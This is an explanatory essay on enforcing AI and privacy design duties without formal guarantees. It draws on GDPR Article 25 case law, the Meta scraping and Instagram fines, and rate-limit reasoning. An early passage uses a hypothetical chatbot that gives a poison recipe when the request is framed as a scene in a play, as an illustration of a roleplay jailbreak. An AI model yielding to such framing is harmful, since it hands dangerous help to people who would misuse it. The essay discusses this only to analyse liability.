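# Can a legal duty to build safety into AI systems be enforced without formal guarantees?

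## What a duty to build in safety requires, and what a formal guarantee is

A design duty is a legal obligation to build a protection into a system from the start rather than repair harm afterwards. The longest-running general example in software is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has required organisations to design the protection of personal data into their systems since 25 May 2018. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have since placed safety duties on companies that train large AI models.

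It can be hard to prove whether a company has met such a duty. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for help in making a poison. Some months after release, users find that the chatbot gives the recipe if they ask for it as a scene in a play. The regulator concludes that the company did not build the model safely. The company replies that it ran thousands of test prompts, hired outside testers, fixed what they found and did all that anyone could have expected. Nobody has a mathematical proof that the model was safe or that it was not, so someone must decide the case without one. European privacy regulators have been deciding roughly similar disputes for more than eight years, under a three-paragraph provision.

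### The text of Article 25

Article 25 of the GDPR binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, such as a hospital, shop or social network. Paragraph 1 sets out the duty of data protection by design, which requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the law's data protection principles into practice "in an effective manner". Those principles include collecting no more data than the purpose needs (data minimisation) and deleting it when the purpose ends. The paragraph's only example of a measure is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere.

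Whether a measure is appropriate depends on a balance of the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. A hospital's patient files therefore need stronger protection than a bakery's mailing list. The European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators sit, adopted the final version of its guidance, Guidelines 4/2019, in October 2020. According to the summary in *Data protection by design and by default* (Rijo, 2026), the Board treats the state of the art as a moving standard, so a measure that was good enough in 2018 may fall short today even if the law has not changed. Cost can guide the choice of measure, but the Board does not accept it as "a ground to not implement" protection at all.

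The Board puts most weight on effectiveness. It prescribes no particular measures, but controllers must show that the ones they choose work, either with indicators such as a fall in complaints or with a documented rationale for the choice. Both kinds of evidence are rather weak, because people complain only about what they notice, and a controller can write a rationale without ever checking the system. The second option leaves room for checklist compliance, in which a controller shows compliance through documents and procedures without showing that the protection works.

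Finally, under paragraph 1, the duty applies both when the controller chooses its means of processing and for as long as the processing runs. The Board counts buying software as part of the design stage and applies the duty to old systems as well as new ones.

Paragraph 2 requires data protection by default. Unless the user acts, a system may process only the data that each purpose needs. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The Board's example is an online bookshop that makes date of birth and phone number mandatory at the checkout, although neither is necessary to sell a book. The paragraph also forbids defaults that open personal data to "an indefinite number of natural persons", as a public profile does. It does not mention cost or the state of the art, and Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection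 by Design and by Default*, reads this part of the duty as applying "apparently without qualification", though he calls the duty as a whole qualified. The word "appropriate" remains, but an inspector can check a default by opening a new account, which is much easier than judging whether an engineering team weighed risk against cost correctly.

Under paragraph 3, a controller may use an approved certificate as part of its evidence. A controller with a certificate can still be fined for breaching Article 25, up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

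The idea is much older than the law. In *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, Dewitte traces it to software engineers, especially David Chaum, who developed methods for anonymous messages and untraceable payments in the early 1980s. In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority and the research institute TNO wrote a report on such "privacy-enhancing technologies" at the request of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. Ann Cavoukian, who worked in that office and later led it, developed the broader notion of privacy by design in the 1990s and later condensed it into seven voluntary principles. An international conference of privacy commissioners endorsed them unanimously in 2010. The EU's 1995 directive mentioned measures at the design stage mainly for security, and only the GDPR turned the broader idea into a duty backed by fines.

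### Who escapes the duty

A shop that buys its customer database from a software company is a controller, but the software company is not if it only sells the product. Under Recital 78, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, makers of products and applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, but they are not required to. A 2022 European standard, EN 17529, contains design requirements for manufacturers, but following it is voluntary. So the law places the duty on the shop, which often cannot change the code, and not on the company that wrote it.

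The EU is now revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's proposal left Article 25 unchanged, but some member states suggested amending it. The presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, took up their suggestion in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, and added the words "and processor" after "controller". A processor is a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf, such as a cloud host or a payroll service. The presidency reasoned that controllers would find it easier to comply, and to write contracts with their suppliers, if the suppliers had a design duty of their own. Bygrave records that the European Parliament wanted to include processors when the EU first negotiated the GDPR, but did not succeed.

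The change remained in later drafts. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* described it in the text of 27 May. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also included it. Under that draft, processors would have to apply data protection by design to the "offered means and services", while the controller would remain solely responsible for deciding the purposes. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the Parliament come next, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

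Those drafts would only narrow the gap. The duty would cover a cloud service that stores customer records, but not a company that sells a program for customers to run on their own machines. Such a company handles nobody's data, so it is neither controller nor processor.

The push to put legal duties on makers as such comes largely from Germany. The federal government's reform agenda of 4 December 2025 would shift some responsibilities to the manufacturers and providers of standard IT products, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *German Government Proposes GDPR Reform to Shift Responsibility to Manufacturers*. Germany's data protection authorities support this shift, which they recommended as early as 2019. They also want makers to declare that their products comply with the GDPR.

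The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, drafted legal wording for a duty on manufacturers in its *Digital Omnibus* of April 2026. Manufacturers would have to design their products so that controllers can obey the law without "disproportionate modifications", and they would be liable to people harmed by their acts or omissions. The federation argues that manufacturers often decide the architecture and default settings, so controllers are held responsible for choices they did not make. vzbv is a lobby group and its text sets out what it wants, but the regulators who enforce Article 25 agree about the problem. The Parliament has many other proposals to consider. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaigners at noyb, analyses over 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package.

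A business that builds a customer service bot on another company's language model is in much the same position as the shop that bought its database. It can write instructions for the model and filter the answers, but it did not choose the training data and may be unable to retrain the model. The newer AI laws deal with this by placing duties directly on the model developer, the company that trains the model and makes it available.

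### Who has to prove what

Civil lawyers, especially in France, distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result. A doctor owes an obligation of means, so she must treat the patient as a careful doctor would but does not promise a cure. A carrier owes an obligation of result, so it must deliver the parcel. The distinction matters most when something goes wrong and nobody knows why. A patient who stays ill has to prove that the doctor was careless. The sender of a lost parcel has to prove only that it never arrived, and the carrier then pays unless it can show that the loss had an outside cause it could neither foresee nor prevent.

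In the case of the chatbot and the poison, the classification could decide the outcome by itself. If the developer owes a result, it breached its duty when the chatbot gave the recipe. If it owes means, the regulator has to show that a diligent developer would have tried the trick with the play or trained the model differently. To show that, the regulator needs to know what other developers were doing at the time and what this one knew. Lawmakers have an obvious reason to prefer obligations of means where nobody can promise the result, but under such an obligation failure alone proves little.

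Article 25(1) of the GDPR imposes an obligation of means, since it lists factors for the controller to weigh. The rule in Article 25(2) against making personal data public by default comes close to an obligation of result. The GDPR also departs from the usual pattern of proof, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. Even a controller that owes only reasonable effort must therefore produce evidence of that effort. Missing records count against the controller, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim they would more often hurt the claimant.

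*I v Finland* (2008), which Bygrave treats as a forerunner of the GDPR's Article 25, shows why that matters. A woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her records at a public hospital. The hospital's system did not keep a full log of who opened which file, so nobody could establish whether she was right. The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Finland had failed to protect her private life. The judges held that a right to claim compensation was not enough and that she was entitled to "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access".

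That wording requires a result, which makes it stricter than anything in Article 25(1). The judges could find a violation without a proven leak because the missing log was itself the defect. Its absence also deprived the patient of the evidence she needed, so requiring her to prove the intrusion would have rewarded the hospital for keeping poor records. The case concerned the duties of a state, and the court relied heavily on the special sensitivity of health data. Bygrave sees little reason to limit the reasoning to such data, though he concedes that it is uncertain how far it extends.

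### What a formal guarantee is

A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a system has a precisely defined property. The definition of that property is called the specification.

The search function in a phone's contact list is a small example of all three. The specification might require it to return the position of a given name if that name is in the list, and to report "absent" if it is not. One assumption is that the list is in alphabetical order. The program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the name, and repeats the step on what is left.

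To prove that this works, we show that if the name is anywhere in the list, it is always in the part the program has not yet discarded. At the start that part is the whole list, so the claim holds. If the middle entry comes before the wanted name in the alphabet, so does every earlier entry, because the list is in order, and the program can discard that half without losing the name. The same argument works in the other direction. Each step shortens the remaining part, so the search must end, either at the name or with nothing left, in which case the name was never in the list. This short proof covers every ordered list of any length.

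Textbook proofs of binary search, which searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, rest on an easily missed assumption that numbers have no upper limit. To find the middle of the part being searched, many programs add the positions of its two ends and divide by two. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it failed on very large lists, after some nine years in use. The sum of the two positions could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest whole number the program's variables could hold, and the result then turned negative.

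A specification can also leave out requirements that matter. A proof that a phone's search finds the right contact doesn't show whether the phone sends the whole contact list to an advertiser.

Unlike a formal proof, testing gives certainty only about the cases tested. If an engineer runs ten thousand searches and checks the answers, her confidence about other searches depends on how well she chose those cases. Bloch's error went undetected because few people had lists of a billion entries. Good tests are still evidence about the program, but checklist compliance may not be, because a signed form recording that the team held a design review would look the same whether or not the search worked.

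Privacy engineers have a formal guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the safety of a large AI model as a whole. The first difficulty is stating precisely what to prove. "Does not help a poisoner" is too vague to prove, unlike "returns the position of the name", because the same chemistry may be useful to a student, a novelist and a murderer.

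### Four meanings of "enforceable"

People who argue over whether a design duty is enforceable often mean different things by "enforceable". Some call a duty unenforceable if the developer could not have known beforehand what the law required. Scholars have made this complaint about Article 25, whose wording some of them consider too vague to apply. A formal specification would solve this problem, but a published standard or a series of earlier decisions on similar products might too.

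Others ask what evidence could show a breach. A screenshot may be enough for a public default. For the chatbot, a regulator might need the developer's test records and would have to persuade someone that the tests were inadequate.

A finding must also withstand review in court. A judge can annul a large fine years after a regulator announces it, based on the facts, the interpretation of the duty or the procedure. A settlement, however large, does not show whether the finding would have withstood review.

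Whether a regulator fines a company is a separate question from whether the company changes its design. A company may pay a fine and leave its product unchanged if the fine costs less than a redesign. Another may redesign its product before any regulator contacts it, because it saw a competitor fined.

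## What 177 European privacy-by-design decisions show

Two reviews have examined how regulators apply Article 25 of the GDPR in their published decisions. Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, analysed 177 decisions by 26 data protection authorities in 24 countries, from the start of the GDPR to 31 December 2023. For each one, he recorded which measures the authority found missing and what it said about cost, risk and the state of the art. He reads Article 25(1) together with Articles 5(2) and 24(1), which make the controller responsible for complying and for being able to show it, so some of the decisions he analysed rest on those provisions instead.

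*Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, covered 92 cases from before March 2023, 82 decided by authorities and 10 by courts. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 authority decisions involving Article 25 and kept the cases they thought most important, so the 92 are not a representative sample. Neither review can show how often regulators examined a system and found it acceptable, because an authority that finds no breach has less reason to publish anything.

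Dewitte also counted how often the article appears in two public databases. Of 2,173 entries in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online list of fines, 167 (just under 8 per cent) relied on Article 25(1). On GDPRhub, a larger collection of decisions, 353 of 3,089 mentioned Article 25(1) or one of the two related provisions. The tracker's 167 fines amount to about thirty a year across Europe, enough to show that regulators use the article. Far fewer decisions clarify what it requires. For many of the 177, Dewitte could enter only "Nothing specific" for what the authority had said about the design duty.

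### What authorities punish

The largest group of decisions concerns controllers that had not assessed the risks of their processing, or had assessed them badly. Others concern missing documentation, missing internal policies, weak access controls, unencrypted data, untrained staff and untested systems.

Otavamedia, a Finnish magazine publisher, is a typical case. After it changed its email provider, people's requests to see or delete their data did not reach customer service for seven months. The Finnish authority fined it €85,000. The company had set up a contact address but had not checked that it still worked. The authority said the company should have prepared test cases and run them before and after the switch.

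Norway's data protection authority fined St. Olavs Hospital for not logging what staff did with certain files, so nobody could confirm whether anyone had looked at them improperly. The defect was much the same as in *I v Finland*. A health authority in Friuli, Italy, paid a €70,000 fine after giving all its employees the same access profile, which let them open the records of patients they were not treating. It was fined for leaving the default settings of an outside supplier's software unchanged.

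An intruder used a lecturer's credentials to get into the Warsaw University of Technology's admissions system and download data on students, applicants and staff. The university ran antivirus software, installed updates and monitored its logs. Poland's data protection authority found this insufficient because nobody had formally assessed the risk of such an attack or tested the application for weaknesses. The university had also scrambled its passwords with an old method, MD5, without adding the random value that makes scrambled passwords harder to recover. The authority fined the university about €9,900.

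In all four cases the authority could point to a specific step that the controller had left out. Whether the hospital has a log, for example, is a yes-or-no question. The authority never had to decide whether a serious and well-documented effort was serious enough, as it would with a chatbot company that ran thousands of tests and still missed one way to trick the chatbot.

Most of these fines are small. A Hungarian employer paid about €2,860 for having no rules on access to absent employees' email, and a Romanian apartment owners' association paid €500 over its security cameras. The fines of hundreds of millions of euros on Meta and TikTok are exceptions.

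A duty to design for safety ought to apply before anything has gone wrong, but authorities disagree about whether they can enforce it that early. The Italian authority found that the phone company Iliad had breached the duty by making new customers accept marketing to activate a SIM card, even though Iliad had not used anyone's data for marketing. The authority issued only a warning. The Austrian authority refused to act for a man who said that a public repository left his data exposed, because he could not show that anyone had looked at it. The Austrian approach defeats much of the purpose of a design duty, since the person at risk has to wait for the harm and then prove it.

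### What the decisions leave out

Dewitte draws four conclusions from his review, all of them critical of how authorities reason.

He found no decision in which an authority punished a breach of Article 25(1) independently of the GDPR's other rules. Even the Irish authority's €265 million fine on Meta, formally for breaches of Article 25 alone, rested on the company's failure to protect two of the GDPR's general principles. This is partly because the article has little content apart from those principles.

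Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that authorities often find a breach of Article 25(1) without citing any of the principles in Article 5. This seems to contradict his claim, but both can be true if the authority cites some other provision. In the Otavamedia case, for instance, the other breaches concerned people's rights to see and erase their data.

Authorities also often add Article 25(1) to a list of breaches without saying why. They can do this in nearly any decision with no extra effort, because a company that breaks any GDPR rule has, almost by definition, failed to take the measures that would have prevented the breach. Dewitte worries that this habit reduces the article to "an ornamental role".

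His third complaint is that authorities rarely weigh the factors that the article lists. Few explain how they estimated the cost of a measure or how much weight they gave it. The limited evidence suggests that cost hardly works as a defence. Bologna's airport ran an application for whistleblowers without encrypting their reports, and argued that encryption would be too expensive and that only appointed technicians had access. The Italian authority rejected both arguments and fined the airport €40,000. Dewitte found no case among the 177 decisions where an authority accepted a small budget as a reason for weaker protection. He thinks this is right, because otherwise a poor company could run a dangerous system more cheaply than a rich one.

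Regulators find the state of the art harder to assess, because they have to know what was technically available at the time. When the European Data Protection Board had to judge TikTok's age checks in 2023, it said it lacked the information to reach a firm conclusion. In a survey the Board published in 2022, 77 per cent of national authorities said they had too little money and 87 per cent said they had too few staff.

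A Dutch court tested such a claim without doing the engineering itself. A man had won the right to correct his medical file at the state employee insurance agency, but the agency only attached the correction as an annex, which a reader could easily miss. The agency said it had looked into several ways to make the correction more visible and found none technically feasible. The judges asked what research it had done, received a brief summary of the results, and held that this did not support the conclusion. This placed the burden of explaining the state of the art on the agency, which knew the system.

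Authorities rarely say what the controller should have done instead, so other companies can learn from a decision only that a certain arrangement was not good enough. When the Italian authority ordered TikTok in 2021 to keep children under 13 off the platform, it rejected a system in which users simply state their age but did not name a method it would accept.

Two decisions about remote exams during the pandemic show that a reasoned approval can be much more useful to other organisations than a fine. Bocconi University in Milan used a program that recorded students on video, noted which applications they had open and flagged suspicious behaviour. The Italian authority fined the university €200,000 for collecting too much data and keeping it too long, in this case for five years or more. The IT University of Copenhagen also recorded video, sound and screens, but the Danish authority approved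 its system and explained why. The university had compared the products on the market and picked the least intrusive, which recorded only during the exam. It encrypted the recordings, restricted access to them and deleted them after 21 days. Another university could copy that arrangement with some confidence, at least in Denmark, but would mainly learn what to avoid from the Italian fine.

### Checklists and the limits of paperwork

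Controllers have to look outside the decisions to learn what is enough, and many lists are available. The French authority publishes a catalogue of controls, and the Spanish one a guide to privacy design strategies and technologies. The Norwegian authority goes through software development stage by stage and suggests a checklist for the design work. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 31700, which has 30 requirements for building privacy into consumer products and services. Meeting the standard does not by itself make a company compliant with the GDPR, but the company may find the standard useful as evidence.

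The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) also list "key elements" for each data protection principle, which the Board describes as neither exhaustive nor binding. The Board accepts that standards and codes of conduct can help, but requires every controller to check for itself that a measure is suitable and effective for its own processing.

The EDPB suggests several measurements as proof, including a fall in complaints, the percentage of false positives or false negatives, the time taken to answer people's requests, and expert assessments. An error rate can at least reveal poor performance, but the controller chooses what to measure, and a company with a poor access system and a fast complaints desk could choose to measure the complaints desk.

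Checks on data protection can easily become checks on documents. The UK's Information Commissioner audited 11 groups of schools, with their consent, and found that 72 per cent had not documented or explained their measures for minimising and pseudonymising data. That is a failing because the law requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, but a school could have corrected it by writing the missing documentation, without collecting any less data about its pupils.

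Some authorities have rejected paperwork of this kind. A Polish waste company held a list of addresses where people were in quarantine during the pandemic, and the list reached people who had no right to see it. The company had identified theft by employees as a risk, written procedures, trained its staff and made them sign confidentiality agreements. It also had alarms and encryption. The Polish authority found these measures too general because none dealt with the risk that an employee who was allowed to have the list might leave a printout on a desk or photograph it. The authority reprimanded the company and ordered it to inform the people on the list.

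The Irish authority reasoned similarly after twelve data breaches at Meta. The company offered pages from its internal wiki as evidence of its security measures, but the authority held that high-level descriptions were not enough without concrete evidence of how the company had assessed risk. It also found that the Irish Credit Bureau could not show compliance, because the bureau had kept no record of changes to its code together with the results of the tests it should have run before making them.

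The Irish authority responded to general documents by demanding more specific ones. That is an improvement, because a test record tied to a particular code change is harder to produce after the fact and can show that the test failed. It does not show whether the test was a good one. The Polish authority did not have to ask for more documents, since the leak had already shown what the procedures missed.

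### Is the article too vague to enforce?

Several legal scholars predicted that Article 25 would fail because of its wording. Ari Waldman, an American law professor, wrote in 2020 that its language was so vague that the provision was meaningless, and that it had "no identity of its own". Bygrave had argued in 2017 that the text hampers communication between lawmakers and the engineers who build information systems, and that heavy fines under it would not be easy to impose. Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good wrote in 2020 that large fines would be improper while the article's requirements were unclear. *Exploring the Relationships Between Privacy by Design Schemes and Privacy Laws* (Aljeraisy, Rana and colleagues, 2022) gives vague regulation as one key reason why developers struggle to comply.

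Dewitte replies that the vagueness is deliberate and useful. If lawmakers had listed the required measures in 2016, the list would now be out of date, and controllers could have ignored any risk that was not on it. He cites the Spanish authority's decision to ban a facial recognition system that the supermarket chain Mercadona used to keep people with earlier offences, such as theft, out of its shops. The authority's reasons included that such systems make many errors when trained on too few or too similar faces, and that a wrong match can lead to discrimination. The GDPR does not mention error rates in facial recognition, and the authority derived this objection from the general duty to deal with risks at the design stage. But it also held that Mercadona had no legal basis for the processing, so it is unclear whether the design argument would have been enough on its own.

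His other example comes from the EU's Court of Justice. A subscriber of another phone company asked Proximus, a Belgian telecoms operator, to remove his details from its directories. The GDPR expressly requires a controller to pass such a request on to those who received the data from it. The Court relied on the broad wording of Articles 5(2) and 24(1) to hold that Proximus also had to inform the operator that had supplied the data. A closed list of duties would probably not have included this one.

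Regulators have been able to punish breaches, contrary to the prediction that they couldn't. They have issued well over a hundred fines that cite the article, including some of the largest under the GDPR, and Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude from their own cases that it can be enforced. Waldman's complaint that the article has no identity of its own has proved much more accurate than that prediction. Dewitte disputes the complaint as a reading of the law, but his review found that authorities never apply the article independently and often cite it without argument, roughly as one would expect if Waldman were right.

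There is also some direct evidence that the wording produces inconsistent results. The Belgian authority decided several cases about the unlawful use of personal data in election campaigns. It found a breach of Article 25 in one, and in four others it fined the controllers only under different provisions. If the same authority cannot apply the article consistently to similar facts, a company's lawyers will find it hard to predict its decisions.

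Dewitte's defence works best if the decisions gradually supply the detail that the legal text leaves out. He expects this to take years and urges authorities to publish more of their reasoning, including what now appears only in investigators' reports and the parties' submissions. His evidence shows little progress by the end of 2023. An open standard stays current only if someone keeps explaining what it requires, and most authorities were not doing so.

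Scholars also disagree about how strict a duty the word "effective" creates. Lina Jasmontaite and her co-authors argued in 2018 that it creates an obligation of result, because controllers may choose any measure that achieves the protection. Dewitte rejects this and sees an obligation of means, because Article 25(1) lists factors to weigh. The Irish authority has likewise denied that the provision imposes strict liability, and the Court of Justice has taken a similar view of the GDPR's security duty. The difference seldom matters in the smaller cases, since authorities can usually name a simple step that the controller skipped, but it would matter a great deal for a controller that had skipped nothing obvious.

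### The proposal to require privacy technologies

Rubinstein and Good want to make the article less vague by requiring controllers to use privacy-enhancing technologies once these are mature. These technologies include differential privacy and several cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a cloud company compute on data that it cannot read. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person could show a website that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. Under such a rule, an inspector could check whether the controller used the technology and whether it did so correctly, and the second question would often have a mathematical answer.

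The EDPB says that controllers may use mature privacy technologies where the risk makes them appropriate, but that these technologies "do not necessarily cover the obligations of Article 25".

When authorities decide cases, they mostly keep to encryption and pseudonymisation, which the GDPR mentions by name, and show little interest in the more advanced methods. Several discuss those methods favourably in guidance, though. The Catalan authority, for example, thinks differential privacy may be able to make datasets anonymous. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found one exception among the decisions, in Norway. The national sports confederation had exposed the data of 3.2 million people online for 87 days while testing a new cloud system. The Norwegian authority suggested that it could have used synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) for the test. The fine, however, was for breaching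 articles other than the one on privacy by design.

A Greek decision came closer to prescribing a technical standard. The phone company Cosmote kept a year of call and location data for statistics and said it had anonymised them, but it had only pseudonymised them and still held the keys. The Greek authority ruled that data kept for statistics had to be anonymised, and attributed €1.3 million of a €6 million fine to the breach of Article 25(1). It could require this because anonymisation has a fairly clear test, which is whether anyone can still identify the people in the data by means reasonably likely to be used.

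A general requirement would need someone to decide when a technology is mature. German law has a useful scheme for this, which goes back to a 1978 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The scheme has three levels. The lowest covers methods that most practitioners already accept, and the highest covers whatever current research can do. The middle level, the state of the art, covers the most effective methods available on the market. The judges noted that this level is harder to apply, because a court can establish what most practitioners do by asking them but has to assess the technical facts itself to find out what works best.

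The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tried to do that work in advance. In 2015 it published a method for a board of experts to rate the quality of each privacy technology and place it on a scale from "idea" through "pilot" and "product" to "outdated". In 2016 it released a prototype website to collect the ratings. Few people used the site, and ENISA has since discontinued it, at least publicly. Dewitte regrets this but understands why large companies had little incentive to contribute, since doing so would have revealed their protective measures to competitors and regulators.

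Even a working list of mature technologies would not have prevented most of the failures described above. No cryptographic method would have made Otavamedia's email reach customer service, and the Norwegian hospital needed an ordinary access log. The proposal suits a narrower set of cases, such as published statistics and shared datasets, where engineers can state precisely what they are protecting.

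## The Irish fines on Meta and TikTok for scraping and public defaults

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposed the exceptionally large fines on both Meta and TikTok. It leads GDPR cases against many of the biggest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Before the DPC adopts a decision on such a company, it must show a draft to the other national authorities. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute and the DPC must follow its ruling.

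Four DPC decisions between 2022 and 2024 rest wholly or partly on Article 25. Two followed attacks on Facebook features, and in these the DPC had to judge whether Meta had built the features carefully enough. The other two, on Instagram and TikTok, dealt largely with the default settings for children's new accounts.

### How outsiders matched phone numbers to profiles

A contact importer lets new users find friends without searching for them one at a time. A user allows the app to upload the phone numbers in her address book, the service compares them with its members' registered numbers, and the app shows her the matching members.

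The service cannot easily check whether the numbers come from a real address book. A scraper (someone who collects data from a website automatically) can write a program that imitates the app and uploads every possible number. Irish mobile numbers that start with 087, for example, have seven more digits, so there are only ten million of them. For each number that belongs to a member, the scraper learns whose it is and can copy anything else on the public profile.

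Scrapers did this to Facebook, and in April 2021 a file matching names to phone numbers for about 533 million profiles appeared on a hacking forum. Hiding the number on their profile did not protect users, because a separate setting controlled whether strangers could find the profile by entering the number.

Facebook knew about this kind of abuse by at least April 2018, when Mike Schroepfer, then its chief technology officer, announced that it was disabling search by phone number and email address. He said scrapers had used the feature so widely that they could have copied most users' public profiles. The contact importers could also match phone numbers and email addresses to profiles, in much larger batches, and scrapers could still use them this way until 2019.

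### What the DPC decided about scraping

The DPC opened its inquiry on 14 April 2021 in response to the media reports. It examined how Facebook Search and the contact importers in Facebook Messenger and Instagram worked from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to September 2019 (Data Protection Commission, 2022). On 25 November 2022, in decision IN-21-4-2, the DPC fined Meta €265 million and ordered it to bring its processing into compliance. The other European authorities all agreed with the decision.

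The official summary, EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook "Data Scraping" inquiry* (2022), lists infringements of only Articles 25(1) and 25(2), but the DPC's reasoning also relies on two of the GDPR's general principles. The first, purpose limitation, bars a company from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Members gave Facebook their phone numbers so that friends could find them or to secure their accounts, but strangers used the tools to compile a directory. The second, integrity and confidentiality, requires protection against unauthorised access. The DPC found that Meta had failed to design the tools to uphold these principles, but not that it had breached either principle itself.

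The finding under Article 25(2) concerned the setting for who could look someone up by phone number. It was "everyone" by default, so most members were open to this kind of search without having chosen it.

Under Article 25(1), the DPC had to say what Meta should have done differently, and it pointed to measures available at the time. Meta could have set stricter rate limits, which cap how many lookups one account can make in a given period. It could have used bot detection to look for behaviour that no human user would show, such as uploading thousands of consecutive numbers. Captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, would have slowed an automated upload. With red teaming, in which a company's staff or hired testers attack its systems, Meta might have found the weakness before the scrapers did.

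All of these were ordinary measures in 2018, so the DPC did not need an advanced idea of the state of the art. But the DPC explains little in the decision about how it got from this list to the conclusion that Meta's own measures were inadequate. A company with a contact importer can learn from the decision which kinds of measure to consider, but not how low a rate limit must be or how many scrapers a bot detector must catch. Dewitte found the same weakness across the 177 decisions he studied, and it is more serious here because the fine was so large.

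The gap matters because the DPC also said that Article 25(1) does not impose strict liability, under which Meta would be responsible for the scraping however careful it had been. The file on the forum therefore proved that the scraping had happened, but not that Meta had broken the law. The case depends on whether Meta's measures were reasonable given what it knew and what was available, which is the question the decision treats in least detail. Meta's strongest reply would be that it had some protections and that determined scrapers adapt to any protection. Schroepfer's statement makes that reply harder to accept, since it shows that Facebook had publicly described the same abuse of another tool more than a year before it stopped that abuse in the importers.

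### A limit that an inspector could test

The DPC could have made its reasoning more precise with some multiplication. Suppose a social network has 500 million members, whose phone numbers are spread over two billion possible ones. A scraper controls a certain number of accounts, and the network limits how many new numbers each account may look up in a day. Then:

numbers tested ≤ accounts × lookups per account per day × days

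Suppose the scraper has 2,000 fake accounts and 100 days, and a quarter of the numbers belong to members. The table compares three limits the network might choose.

| Limit for each account | Numbers the scraper can test | Profiles the scraper can match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 2 billion | 500 million |
| 100 a day | 20 million | 5 million |
| 1,000 on the first day, then 20 a day | about 6 million | about 1.5 million |

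Under the loosest limit, the scraper gets the whole membership. A limit of 100 a day cuts the loss by 99 per cent, but a new user with 600 contacts has to wait six days to import them all. The third limit lets that user upload her whole address book at once. It is also stricter over 100 days, because real people rarely acquire twenty new contacts a day for months. It works less well against a scraper who buys new accounts and discards each one after a day.

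A protective default reduces the loss even when the rate limit turns out to be badly chosen. If members can be found by phone number only when they choose to be, and 5 per cent do, a scraper facing the limit of 100 a day matches 250,000 profiles rather than 5 million.

An inspector could test the limit with a handful of accounts. She uploads 1,001 numbers on the first day and checks that the service refuses to answer for the last one. She repeats the test through every tool that accepts phone numbers, because if three tools count lookups separately, a scraper gets three times the allowance. Then she asks for the server logs and finds the highest number of lookups any account made in a day. These checks don't require a proof about Facebook's code as a whole, which nobody could supply.

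The bound resembles a small formal guarantee. Its specification is that no account gets answers for more than a fixed number of new phone numbers a day, and its main assumption is that the scraper has at most 2,000 accounts. The assumption is much harder to check than the specification. With 200,000 accounts, the scraper could test all two billion numbers even if each account were limited to 100 a day. Bot detection matters mainly because it keeps the number of accounts down, and a company can only estimate how well it works, for example by having testers create fake accounts and counting how many survive.

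Someone would still have to choose the limit, and for that choice the duty remains one of means. A regulator could ask the company how many contacts its ordinary users upload and set the limit a little above that. It could then find a breach before any scraping took place, and a company that kept to the limit would have a good defence if scraping happened anyway. However, the limit covers only phone lookups, so it would not affect a scraper who found a way in through email addresses.

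### Children's accounts that anyone could see

The DPC had fined Meta €405 million over Instagram in September 2022, two months before the scraping decision. *A new frontier in children's privacy*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes two practices in the case. Instagram made accounts public by default for everyone who joined, including children from the age of 13. It also published the phone number or email address of children who switched to a business account.

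Instagram's business accounts showed users how many people had visited their profile. Some young users reportedly switched to get these statistics without realising that this made more of their data public, according to MyJoyOnline's *Instagram fined €405m over children's data privacy*. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) held that Meta had failed to take proper account of the risks to children, and Dewitte counts the decision among the many about poor risk assessment. The decision cites eight provisions, including both paragraphs of Article 25 and the duty to carry out a formal impact assessment, according to the DPC's *Inquiry concerning the processing of personal data relating to child users*, so the €405 million fine was not for bad design alone.

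An inspector can establish the default simply by opening an account with the age set to 14 and viewing the profile from a logged-out browser. If the photographs appear, the account is public. The company cannot reply that it ran thousands of tests or hired good engineers, because the system is doing what its designers intended. The dispute is then about how the law applies. In the business account cases, Meta could argue that the children made the change themselves, since Article 25(2) forbids making data public "without the individual's intervention". That argument is weak if a child pressed a button to get visitor statistics and did not understand that it would publish her phone number.

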